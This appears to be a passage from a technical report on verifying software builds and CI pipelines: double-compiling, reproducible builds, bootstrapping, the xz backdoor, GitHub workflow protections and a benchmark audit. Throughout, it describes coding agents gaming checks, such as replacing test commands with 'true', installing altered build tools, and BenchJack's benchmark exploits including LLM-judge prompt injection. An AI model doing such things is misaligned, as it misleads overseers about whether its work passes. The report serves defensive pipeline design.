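For example, a small compiler might build itself from source S, so sP and sA are both S. S describes a compiler that writes compact machine code, while T writes bulky machine code. An attacker may have added a hidden change, H, to the compiler's binary. H inserts a back door when the compiler processes `login` and a copy of H when it processes S.

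Each binary in the table has a behaviour (S, or S with H) and a form (compact or bulky).

| | Clean A | Altered A |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | S, compact | S with H, compact |
| S compiled with A | S, compact | S with H, compact |
| Does A reproduce itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Stage 1: S compiled with T | S, bulky | S, bulky |
| Stage 2: S compiled with stage 1 | S, compact | S, compact |
| Is stage 2 identical to A? | Yes | No |

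Both versions of A reproduce themselves, so the self-rebuilding test cannot distinguish them. Stage 1 differs from both because T writes bulky code, so a tester who stopped there would suspect even the clean compiler. The second compilation removes the differences caused by T's bulky code, leaving only those caused by a difference in behaviour.

Now suppose T also contains a hidden change. If that change only adds a back door to `login`, the results in the table stay the same, because the test doesn't compile `login`. If T inserts H when it compiles S, then H is in stage 1, and stage 1 copies it into stage 2, so the altered A passes and the clean A fails. If T inserts a different self-copying change, stage 2 contains that change instead, and neither version of A matches. To get an altered A past the test, an attacker therefore needs a change in T that has exactly the same effect on stage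 2 as the change in A.

### Assumptions

Depending on which assumption is false, either an unaltered compiler fails the test, which wastes the tester's time, or an altered compiler may pass.

| Assumption | Likely result if false |
|---|---|
| The compiler described by sP always gives the same output for the same input | False alarm |
| The tester has the sources, settings and libraries that really produced A | False alarm |
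| T interprets the language of sP in the way sP requires | False alarm |
| sP contains no attack of its own | False pass |
| T does not put A's hidden change into stage 1 | False pass |
| The machines, file copies and comparison are honest | False pass |

The first of these properties is determinism, which a compiler can lack if its output depends on random numbers, memory addresses, the order in which parallel tasks finish, or the time of day. Developers can usually control these. For example, GCC, the GNU project's compiler collection, lets the user fix the starting value for its random numbers. T does not have to be deterministic, because only the behaviour of its output matters.

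A tester needs the right build details as well as the right sources. Cox's first two altered binaries differed only because each contained the name of its source file. GCC's binary contains the full path of the folder where it was built, so a tester who builds it in another folder gets a mismatch.

T can be slow, limited, full of bugs or even malicious, as long as none of this affects how it translates sP. If sP uses an unusual language extension, the tester can adapt it before compiling, but that step counts as part of T and must be just as trustworthy.

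Wheeler explains why people shouldn't just use T for everything. T may be unsuitable for daily work, and they would again be relying on a single compiler. With DDC, an attacker has to alter both A and T, and may not know which compiler the tester will choose as T. An organization could write a simple compiler for this purpose and keep it secret. A compiler much older than A is also a good candidate, since it is unlikely to contain code aimed at a program that did not yet exist.

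Two compilers might share a fault. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different programmers wrote to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the experiment used a million test inputs, whereas DDC depends on one pair, sP and sA, which mature compilers are likely to handle correctly. Nobody writes a self-copying back door by accident, either. This answer is convincing for accidental faults, but against a deliberate attacker the result depends on how separate the two compilers and their suppliers are.

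An altered operating system could also defeat the comparison by showing the tester a clean copy of A while running a different file. Wheeler recommends shutting down the suspect system and reading its storage from another machine, then running the test on an isolated computer that does nothing else. If testers have the source for the operating system and other tools, they can also include those in A. This leaves an attacker fewer places to hide malicious code but makes the rebuild much larger.

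### Demonstrations on real compilers

Wheeler applied DDC to a small C compiler called tcc, two versions of a small Lisp compiler, and the C compiler in GCC.

| Compiler tested | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Match, after two small repairs to tcc |
| Lisp compiler, clean | GNU Clisp | Match |
| Lisp compiler, deliberately altered | GNU Clisp | Mismatch |
| GCC 3.0.4 (C compiler) | Intel C++ Compiler 11.0 | Match, after a repair to the build process |

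At first tcc failed the comparison, for two harmless reasons. One was a known bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers. When tcc compiled itself, the bug affected the code that checks whether a number fits in one byte, so the resulting compiler sometimes used a six-byte instruction where a three-byte one would do. Both instructions had the same effect, but the files differed. The other cause was a number type that used only 10 bytes of a 12-byte space. Nothing set the last two bytes, so their contents varied. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the files were identical.

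The test is evidently sensitive enough to detect two stray bytes. It provides weaker evidence that this copy of tcc was safe, because GCC both built the original tcc and served as T, so a hidden change in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison. Wheeler was using tcc to try out the method and had good reason to think it was clean.

Of the compilers tested, only the altered Lisp compiler contained a known attack. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written it together with a clean version. Both produced identical code for a program that calculates factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. But when given a stand-in for `login`, the altered compiler produced a program whose output identified it as the incorrect one. DDC correctly distinguished the two compilers. Wheeler then listed the differences between the altered compiler and stage 2, which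 immediately showed that the extra code looked for the `login` program.

The cause of a mismatch was easier to find than usual because these Lisp compilers write their machine code as readable lists of instructions. With an ordinary binary, a mismatch still shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause can take a long time.

Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method works at full size. He and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate it, so Wheeler built a fresh copy to test. Finding a version that suited both compilers was also difficult, because Intel's compiler could not easily handle the source of three newer versions of GCC, and Fedora's GCC could not compile version 3.1.1.

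Even the fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 failed to match at first. Its documentation described a full rebuild in several rounds, but the build scripts copied one library from an earlier round because its file looked up to date, so the finished compiler mixed code from two compilers. Once Wheeler forced a rebuild of the library, all seven files, nearly 7.9 million bytes in total, matched.

The match covered the C compiler and its support files. It did not cover the assembler, the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program), the standard C library or the operating system. A hidden change in any of these could have escaped the test. The demonstrations show that DDC can detect a known attack in a small compiler, and that an industrial-size compiler without hidden changes can pass. Nobody in these experiments tried to defeat the test, so the evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker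 comes from the proofs, which depend on their assumptions.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the binary corresponds to its source, if the assumptions hold. If the source contains a back door or an ordinary bug, the binary will contain it too, and the check will still produce a match. Wheeler mentions that, in 2016, Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was found to be quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled, and that these calls could report on the programs' use. DDC would not typically detect something like that, because the compiler's source could specify it.

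In the Makefile example from the start of this report, the agent replaced the test commands with `true`. An independent rebuild from the same files would reproduce that edit. Someone has to read the Makefile to detect the edit, or a rule has to prevent the agent from changing the file.

DDC makes it worthwhile to read a compiler's source. Without it, a reviewer could approve every line and still know little about the binary. Reviewers need to read sP as well as sA. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack in which the attacker adds malicious code to version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 builds version 3, the attack can continue in the binary. Testing version 3 with version 2 as sP will still produce a match, because stage 1 contains the same attack. Comparing the sources of versions 1 and 3 does not reveal the attack, so somebody has to examine every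 change in between.

A mismatch proves only that at least one of the conditions for a match is false, and the tester still has to find out which. Most of the mismatches in the demonstrations came from bugs or faulty build scripts, not attacks.

### A separate path for pipelines

Coding agents can tamper with a pipeline in much simpler ways than Thompson's, as the studies of test editing show, but the same problem arises wherever a tool helps to check itself. Suppose a CI machine uses an installed copy of a project's build tool to build and test each new version of that tool. An agent with access to the machine could install an altered copy that adds the same alteration to every version it builds. The repository would show no sign of the change. Restoring the test files before grading would not help, because the altered program is not one of those files, and it would report that its replacement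 had passed.

The agent can alter the installed tool, so it can also alter every verdict the tool produces, including verdicts about the tool itself. Running the same check more often adds no protection. The pipeline needs at least one path from the source to the verdict that does not pass through the tool or anything else the agent can alter.

DDC provides such a path for compilers. The suspect binary takes no part in producing stage 2 and is used only at the end, when the two are compared. The comparison only checks whether the two files contain the same bits, so the program that does it is small enough for people to examine completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. It would be much harder to trust a program that had to determine whether two different binaries were equivalent.

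Applying the full method to a pipeline can take a lot of work, because few in-house build tools have a second implementation. Wheeler notes that the second compiler, T, is easier to write because it can be slow and needs to handle only one program. But if the agent that maintains the tool also writes T, it can change both. T was itself built by an earlier compiler, which is one reason other projects start their builds from very small binaries.

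To pass DDC, an attacker has to alter T in advance, which is difficult if the tester has not chosen T yet. A team could therefore choose the second tool only after the agent has finished, and run it on a machine the agent has never used.

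## Rebuilding software independently from source

Diverse double-compiling checks compilers. For a project's other published programs, a simpler comparison is often enough. Someone who took no part in the original build repeats it on another machine and checks whether the two files are identical. If an attacker or an agent altered the output on the first machine, the files will differ.

Rebuilding independently is useful only if two honest builds produce the same file. Levsen (2026) gives the usual definition in *reproduce.debian.net*: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. As with double-compiling, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, and people still have to read that source.

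Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, trace reproducible builds to the 1990s, when the company Cygnus made its GNU programming tools reproducible. In the early 2000s, people commonly believed that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, could not make its packages reproducible. Bitcoin Core became reproducible in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their money. The Tor Browser became reproducible in 2013, and Debian developers then took up the idea.

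### Removing accidental differences

Builds tend to pick up details of the machine and the moment.

| Source of variation | How it gets into the file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A tool writes the current date into a program, manual or archive | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| File order | A tool packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
| Build path | The compiler stores the full name of the build folder | Use the same folder, or store relative paths |
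| Randomness | A tool generates a random identifier or ordering | Fix the starting value |
| Tool versions | The build installs whatever compiler or library is newest | Pin exact versions |

Debian developers had documented 422 such problems by November 2023. Drexel and colleagues calculated that 30% of them involved timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% paths. These percentages don't show how many packages were affected, because one problem may affect a single package or thousands.

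`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read when they start. It holds a date, usually that of the last change to the source, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support the variable write that date instead of the current one. Cascadian (2026) notes in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* that GCC and Clang, another major C compiler, both support it.

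This command, for example, packs a folder into an archive:

```
tar --sort=name --mtime="@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner -cf release.tar src
```

The options sort the files by name, give them all the same date and set their owner to zero. Without these options, two people packing identical source files would probably get different archives.

A single overlooked date can stop rebuilt software from matching the original. Drexel and colleagues found one in fwupd, the standard Linux program for updating device firmware. Developers knew that the compression program gzip writes the time into each file's header, but fwupd compressed the affected file with a Python script, which is probably why nobody had noticed. The researchers sent a fix to fwupd's developers, so every version of Linux that packages the new release gets it.

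Unpinned tools are also easy to miss. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Who's reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) gives a two-line container recipe as an example. The first line names a Debian image from a fixed date in 2023, but the second installs GCC without naming a version, so the result depends on what Debian's servers offer on the day of the build.

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes, Solarin tried to build containers from 2,000 GitHub projects, and only 56% produced one. Of those containers, 2.7% were reproducible by default, and better build settings raised this to 21.3%. Many CI jobs run in such containers, so a team that wants to rebuild its pipeline's environment exactly will usually have to repair the container's build recipe first.

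### Recording the build and explaining a mismatch

A rebuilder, an independent party that repeats a build, needs to know which tools the original build used. Debian's build machines record this in a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the exact versions of the installed packages and the hashes of the finished files.

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a different hash. Two rebuilders can therefore check whether their copies of a large program match by exchanging one line of text.

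Comparing hashes can't identify the cause of a mismatch, because one wrong date changes the hash as thoroughly as a back door would. Developers find the cause with diffoscope, which opens both files, then any archives inside them, until it reaches the parts that differ, and converts these to readable text. For example, it might open two copies of a Debian package, then the compressed manual inside each, and show a line where the dates differ.

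Developers can also look for reproducibility problems before a release. According to Cascadian, reprotest builds a program twice under different conditions and, if the results differ, can narrow the cause to a particular variation. Another tool, disorderfs, changes the order in which files are listed to expose builds that depend on it.

### One package from archive to agreement

The program rebuilderd watches the package archive of a Linux distribution and tries to reproduce the files in it. Its documentation uses a small Debian package, `anarchism`, as an example. The check runs as follows:

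1. Debian builds the package and publishes `anarchism_15.3-3_all.deb`, together with the `.buildinfo` file.
2. The rebuilder finds the new package, marks it UNKWN (unknown) and adds it to a queue.
3. A worker machine downloads both files, and a program called debrebuild reads the list of tools from the `.buildinfo` file.
4. Two further programs, debootsnap and mmdebstrap, find those versions in Debian's archive of old packages and install them in a minimal system.
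5. The program sbuild repeats the build inside that system.
6. The worker compares its result with the published package. If they are identical, the package becomes GOOD and the rebuilder can issue a signed statement. If they differ, or the build fails, it becomes BAD and the rebuilder can add a diffoscope report.

A user who relies on a single GOOD result is trusting the rebuilder instead of Debian's build machine. Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asked an audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me" and urged them to set up their own rebuilders. In May 2026 there were five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora.

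*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing from reproducibility until independent parties check the builds and package managers act on the results. On Debian systems, the tool repro-threshold blocks packages that too few rebuilders have confirmed. The user chooses how many of the n rebuilders must sign for a package, and the tool intercepts every download and allows the installation only if at least that many have signed. The Reproducible Builds report for June 2026 describes a demonstration that consults two rebuilders. Every dependency of the package being installed must also pass.

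If the threshold is two, an attacker who controls Debian's build machine must also get both rebuilders to produce or sign for the same altered file, which is hard unless they share a weakness. But a strict threshold also blocks some untampered software, because not every package can be reproduced. Levsen shows a Debian system on which 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, and a strict threshold would have blocked all 60.

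Honest rebuilders can get different results for the same package. In a case from the Reproducible Builds report for May 2026, the Arch Linux rebuilder listed the search tool grep as GOOD (reproducible), but a user's own rebuilder listed it as BAD. The build fetched translations from a remote site, so its result could change whenever the translations did. Because the rebuilding software, rebuilderd, retries failures but not successes, an old GOOD result can hide this dependence. The user suggested repeating successful rebuilds at growing intervals.

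### How much software passes

Debian's next release, forky, is due in 2027. Levsen gives these results for it from reproduce.debian.net on 9 May 2026:

| Type of package | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all processors | 98.3% | 419 |
| amd64 (most PCs and servers) | 97.2% | 512 |
| arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| i386 (older PCs) | 97.0% | 523 |
| ppc64el | 91.1% | 531 |
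| riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |

The lower percentages in the last two rows probably reflect packages still waiting for a rebuild, since riscv64 had the fewest failures. The current stable release, trixie, was at 95.6% for amd64. Its amd64 security updates were at 82.7%, but only 15 source packages failed. Nix, another large package collection, reached 93% in 2024.

On 10 May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian prepares each release in a collection called testing. The day before, the software that admits packages to testing had begun blocking new packages that the rebuilder could not reproduce and updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* overstates the rule. According to Levsen, packages that already failed can stay for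 now, maintainers can request exceptions, and the release team can ignore results on some types of processor.

Debian also runs an older test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. In Reproducible Builds figures from June 2026, 95.4% of forky's amd64 packages passed, 3.3% gave different results and 0.9% failed to build. In a follow-up message, Gevers calls this a stress test and says users instead need to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they install. The stress test also cannot detect a compromised build machine, because it never examines the published file.

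When Drexel and colleagues began their work, 24.2% of Arch Linux packages were not reproducible, compared with 4.8% in the Debian release of the time, according to the Reproducible Builds project's tests of November 2023. The researchers set up an independent rebuilder for Arch at a Swiss university. It checks for new packages every five minutes and runs on a refurbished PC, though a build worker needs at least 32 GB of memory for the largest packages.

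Their rebuilder found the timestamp in fwupd and a fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, which website operators use to obtain security certificates. The build script used the package's version number to choose a library version, then changed that number. The official packages had therefore used one version of the library while the finished script specified another, and a rebuilder could not satisfy both.

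Neither of these was an attack, which is typical. The rebuilderd documentation warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from a non-deterministic build than from a compromise. Suppose attackers have altered one package in 10,000, and 2.8% of honest packages fail to match. Rebuilding would then produce about 280 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that a given mismatch is an attack is about 0.4%. If only 0.1% of honest packages failed, the chance would be about 9%. Fixing harmless failures therefore makes each remaining mismatch much stronger evidence of an attack. It also leaves attackers fewer packages where people already expect a mismatch.

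### Packages that developers build themselves

Debian builds its own packages and records how it built them. On registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, developers build packages themselves and upload the results, and the registry has no complete record of the build. Coding agents frequently install dependencies from these registries.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducible packages from verifiable ones. To verify a package, an outsider must first work out which source, tools and commands its developer used. The researchers automated this for 34,005 packages on PyPI, npm, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Their tool looks for a signed record, then for source information inside the package, and finally guesses from version labels and dates. It then rebuilds the package and accepts the result as a match if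 it differs from the published package only in packing details or in a fixed list of non-executable files and fields.

About 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry, but an outsider could verify a smaller share of all packages. The main obstacle was finding the right source version, and the share of packages with no valid repository link ranged from 14.7% to 42.4% across registries. Most of the remaining mismatches came from unpinned tools and dependencies, files that the CI service generated, and changes to the source.

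Exact matches are much rarer on PyPI. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 12,180 popular releases with two rebuilding tools and found that only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds were identical to the published packages. They wrote a program that uses a set of rules to remove harmless differences before comparing. It accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's, counting only rebuilds that started from the same source as the release.

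Looser comparisons let more untampered packages pass, but they expand the trusted computing base to include the rules for which differences count as harmless. A flaw in those rules could let a malicious difference through.

Builds also become harder to verify over time. In a study described in the Reproducible Builds report for July 2026, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% remained verifiable. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. A team that may want to check an agent's build a year later should keep its own copies of everything the build downloads.

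### Growing a compiler from a readable program

Rebuilders that use the same compromised compiler can all produce the same malicious file. Debian's rebuilders are exposed to this because they deliberately install the same compiler version that the original build used. Double-compiling can test that compiler. Bootstrappable builds instead avoid starting from a compiler that nobody can read. Developers begin with a tiny program and use it to build a series of more capable tools, each from source.

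For many languages, the series of compilers is long. Cascadian gives the example of Rust, where building version 1.95 requires 1.94, which requires 1.93, and so on. mrustc, a separate compiler written in C++, shortens the series. An earlier version could build Rust 1.54, and a newer one can build 1.90. The origin of the C++ compiler still has to be accounted for.

GNU Guix goes furthest. It is a system for installing software whose design centres on tracing programs back to their source, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains. Its developers first cut the ready-made binaries at the start of the chain from 250 MB to 145 MB. In 2023 they announced a chain that starts from a program of 357 bytes:

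1. The seed, hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a text of this kind, so a person can check the seed byte by byte against the explanation beside it.
2. With hex0, the developers build hex1 and then hex2, which let a programmer refer to places in a program by name instead of counting bytes.
3. These tools produce a simple assembler, which turns named instructions into machine code.
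4. The assembler produces a compiler for a small part of the C language, and that compiler builds a fuller one called M2-Planet.
5. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains an interpreter for the language Scheme and a C compiler written in Scheme.
6. Mes compiles a version of tcc, the small compiler from Wheeler's experiments. That builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones until the chain reaches the current compiler.

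In 2019, developers built Mes on three different Linux distributions and obtained identical files. This is good evidence that none of the three compilers they started with had inserted a change of its own.

The chain still requires trust in some ready-made software. An operating system kernel loads and runs every tool, and a malicious kernel could substitute another program or alter a file as the tool writes it. A malicious processor could do the same. Guix also uses a prebuilt interpreter to run its build scripts. Above all, somebody has to read the source of every tool in the chain, including entire old versions of GCC, because a back door in any of them could carry through to the final compiler.

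Double-compiling tests an existing compiler, while bootstrapping builds a new one without using the suspect binary. Bootstrapping doesn't require trusting a second full-size compiler, but it involves many more steps and much more source to read. A team can combine the two by using a compiler built from the seed as the second compiler in a double-compiling test.

A rebuild can start from any of several binaries rather than a single agreed one. The February 2026 Reproducible Builds report describes pnut, a C compiler by Laurent Huberdeau that can build itself and tcc from readable source files and any standard Unix shell. Several independent shells exist, so a tester can choose one at the last moment or repeat the process with another.

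### An edit that every rebuilder repeats

An agent that can edit the repository can tamper with the build without altering a compiler. If it edits the Makefile, as in the earlier example, ten honest rebuilders on ten clean machines will all run the edited Makefile and agree on the result. They will be correct, because the published program does come from the published source and instructions.

In the earlier formula, v = V(x; e), a rebuild on a fresh machine replaces the parts of e that belonged to the original machine, such as an altered download utility or compiler. It keeps the parts that the agent submitted with its code, including the Makefile, the test fixtures and the list of packages to install. If the submitted code overwrites the test report, it will do so on the fresh machine too.

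Ordinary rebuilders compare finished programs. Skipping the tests usually leaves the program unchanged, so rebuilders would not notice that the tests had stopped running. To check a test verdict, someone has to rerun the tests and compare those results as well, using test files and commands from a version the agent could not edit.

Muto and Suzaki argue in *Attestable Build Chain*, which the June 2026 Reproducible Builds report summarizes, that rebuilding cannot show whether the original build used the intended tools and inputs. A rebuild may therefore reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files a build actually reads, an idea related to signed build records.

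Solarin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ignoring each project's CI workflow and rebuilding with the registry's standard command, such as `npm pack` for JavaScript. If someone has tampered with the workflow to add malicious code, the rebuilt package will lack that code and won't match the published one. The protection is limited because `npm pack` can run scripts named in the package's settings file, which an agent may be able to edit. Packages that need special build steps also fail the check.

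### The xz backdoor

In 2024, attackers exploited the same weakness in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had spent years becoming a trusted maintainer, released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden back door. The back door let the attackers run commands remotely on systems where OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, loads the xz library. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it in March while investigating why logins had become slow.

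The attackers put the back door's malicious code in the public repository, disguised as test data, but put the script that started unpacking it only in the release archive, the compressed file of source code that Linux distributions download. The script was in an altered copy of a standard build file, `build-to-host.m4`. Anyone who read the repository would have seen odd compressed test files and nothing that used them.

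The mismatch between the archive and the repository alarmed no one because such mismatches were normal. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that developers of C programs commonly make release archives by hand on their own machines and add generated build scripts.

Debian built its xz package from the release archive. A rebuilder following Debian's records would have used the same archive, run the same altered script and produced the same backdoored library. If the build was otherwise deterministic, the rebuilder would have marked the package GOOD. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* also concludes that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised archive.

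Building straight from the repository would have left the malicious code unused among the test files. Distributions can therefore protect themselves by taking source from repositories instead of release archives, and Debian's packaging tools already support this. Alternatively, developers can make their release archives reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate an archive from the repository and compare the two.

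*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each build or test step in a sandbox that exposes only the files the step should need. Developers expect a compiler to read source code and only the test step to read test files, but the xz attack used test files during compilation. The sandbox would keep the altered script from reaching the code hidden in those files, even if nobody noticed the alteration. The same restriction would stop an agent from smuggling code into a program through test fixtures, but not from replacing the test commands with `true`.

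### Matching a release to its commits

To compare a release with its repository, a reviewer has to know which commit, or saved version, the release came from. The usual clue is a tag, a label such as "v2.1" that developers attach to a commit. But tags can be missing, and developers can move them to another commit. Dietrich and colleagues add that projects change address, and that the commit a tool infers is not always the one the developer published from.

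VCAligner, which Li, Jiang and colleagues presented in 2026, ignores tags and matches the contents of files. For each project, it builds an inverted index that lists every commit containing a given file's content. It then looks up all the files in a release to narrow the search to the commits that fit the release best.

The researchers tested VCAligner on 2,984 PyPI packages from the 4,000 most downloaded projects with public GitHub repositories. Matching by tags appeared to work for 85% of the packages. For the other 15%, reviewers would have had to examine more than 10.3 million commits. VCAligner reduced that number by a factor of about 158, to under 65,000.

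A release may differ from the repository even when it is compared with the right commit. Li and colleagues call files that exist only in the release "path phantoms" and files whose contents have changed "blob phantoms". The altered build file in xz would have been a path phantom, since the repository had no copy of it. Legitimate packaging also adds and changes files, so a reviewer still has to decide which phantoms are harmless, but can do so by reading a short list of files instead of the whole release.

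Checking that a release matches its source does not help against malicious code in the repository itself. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) separates attacks on release packages from attacks through commits, and gives the PHP programming language as an example of an attack through commits. In 2021, attackers broke into the project's Git server and committed a back door. A release built from those commits would have matched an independent rebuild.

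Coding agents also normally work through commits, so a release will match source that includes their edits to the Makefile. Unless a reviewer catches such an edit, the pipeline is protected only if it takes its instructions from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

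## Running the checks where the agent cannot change them

Most tests run the agent's code, and their results have to get back to the project, so a team has to secure the place where the code runs and the channel that reports the result, as well as the source of the test instructions. GitHub's settings can protect the instructions and much of the reporting. Whether the submitted code can interfere with its own test depends mainly on the design of the grader, the program that decides whether a submission passes.

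### Which copy of the workflow runs

GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request. The event that starts a CI run for a pull request determines which copy of the workflow file GitHub uses, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains. The ordinary event, `pull_request`, uses the copy in the merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed change and the existing project. If an agent has edited the workflow file, the edited version runs. The `pull_request_target` event uses the copy on the default branch, the project's main line of development, so editing the workflow file in the pull request has no effect on the run.

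GitHub designed these rules mainly to protect passwords and other secrets from strangers. A stranger can propose a change from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. Under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the stranger's version of the workflow but gives it a read-only access token and no other secrets. This protects the secrets, but the stranger can still edit the workflow to skip the tests and pass. Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow is trustworthy, but the run has access to the project's secrets.

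Until late 2025, `pull_request_target` could take its workflow from any branch that a pull request targeted. Attackers used this to run old workflows with flaws that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` would always take its workflow from the default branch.

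An organisation can also keep the workflow in a separate repository. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule that requires a workflow, stored in a repository the organisation chooses, to pass before a merge. An agent that can write to the project but not to that repository cannot edit the workflow file. GitHub also ignores filters in such a workflow, such as one limiting it to changes in certain folders. An agent therefore cannot avoid the check by choosing which files to change, which helps to meet Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked. The rule blocks direct pushes to the branches it covers, because GitHub runs these workflows only for pull requests and its merge queue.

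An agent's credentials also affect whether it can change workflow files. Apps often act on GitHub through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an app limited access. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, an app needs the `workflow` permission to add or change workflow files, unless an identical file exists at the same path on another branch of the repository. An agent without the permission could therefore restore an outdated workflow from an abandoned branch, so maintainers should delete such branches.

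Since 2026, maintainers have also been able to list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, as GitHub's *About Actions policies* explains. GitHub (2026) suggests using these lists to reserve manual runs for maintainers. The lists do not control which scripts a run executes.

### Direct and indirect edits

An agent can change the pipeline directly by editing the workflow file, or indirectly by editing something the workflow calls. GitHub's documentation gives an example of the indirect route, in which a trustworthy workflow from the default branch fetches a pull request's code and runs `make test`, which follows the pull request's own Makefile. Even a setup step such as `npm install` can execute submitted code.

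Security researchers call this a "pwn request" when the run has access to secrets, and it has led to several attacks on widely used software. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed `actions/checkout`, the standard step for fetching code, so that by default it no longer fetches a fork's proposed code in the most exposed workflows. GitHub was due to extend the block to older supported versions a month later. It was also due to start blocking `pull_request_target` by default on 2 December 2026 in public repositories without their own policy.

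These changes do little to protect a check's result from a coding agent. The new checkout step does not block other ways of fetching code, such as Git commands, and it does not affect pull requests from branches in the same repository, where agents often work. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes to branches whose names start with `copilot/`, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

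Two other GitHub rules do cover indirect edits. A push rule rejects any push that changes a listed file or folder. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, it also applies to every fork but is available only for private and internal repositories. The other rule requires approval from chosen teams when a pull request changes certain files. Maintainers can name up to 15 teams, give each a list of file patterns and require up to ten approvals from each.

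The settings for required reviews are easy to get wrong. GitHub applies file patterns in order, so a later exception can remove protection that an earlier pattern gave. If a team's required approvals are set to zero, GitHub only notifies the team. Unless maintainers choose to cancel approvals after new commits, an agent can edit a pull request after someone has approved it, and the approval still counts. The agent's account must also stay off the reviewing teams and the list of accounts that can bypass the rules.

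| Measure | Edit to the workflow file | Edit to a script, test or setting it calls |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow from the default branch or a separate repository | Does not affect the run | Still affects the run |
| Token without the `workflow` permission | Blocked, unless an identical file is on another branch | Still affects the run |
| Push rule | Blocked if the path is on the list | Blocked if the path is on the list |
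| Required reviewers | Needs approval before merging, if the path is on the list | Needs approval before merging, if the path is on the list |

Reviewers decide whether to merge a pull request, but by the time they look at it, an edited script may already have produced a passing result, which may make them less careful. By default, workflows on Copilot's pull requests don't run until someone with write access approves them, and the person who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the resulting pull request. Requiring approval for the run helps only if the person who approves it reads the scripts first.

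Path rules also work only if the maintainers find every file that the check executes or takes settings from, including files that do not exist yet but that a tool would load automatically. It is safer to run nothing from the pull request except the code under test.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

AI agents can exploit a benchmark when its designers don't separate the submission from the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, then searches for eight classes of flaw. It writes an attack and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible. An attack counts only if it goes through the benchmark's official entry point and uses information and actions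 that a model under test would have.

The table gives one example of each class and relates it to the three causes of a false pass: tampering, leaked answers and weak tests.

| Class of flaw | Example | Cause of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the submission and the tests in one container | Tampering |
| Answers shipped with the test | A public repository holds 5,000 NetArena questions with their answers | Leaked answer |
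| Remote code execution in the grader | AgentBench's grader runs some answers as Python code | Tampering |
| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off | Tampering |
| Weak string matching | WebArena accepts some long answers that merely contain the right word or number | Weak test |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | MLE-bench does not record a failure when a submission makes its scoring code crash | Weak test |
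| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent could have written | Tampering |
| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench container can control the machine's other containers | Makes other flaws worse |

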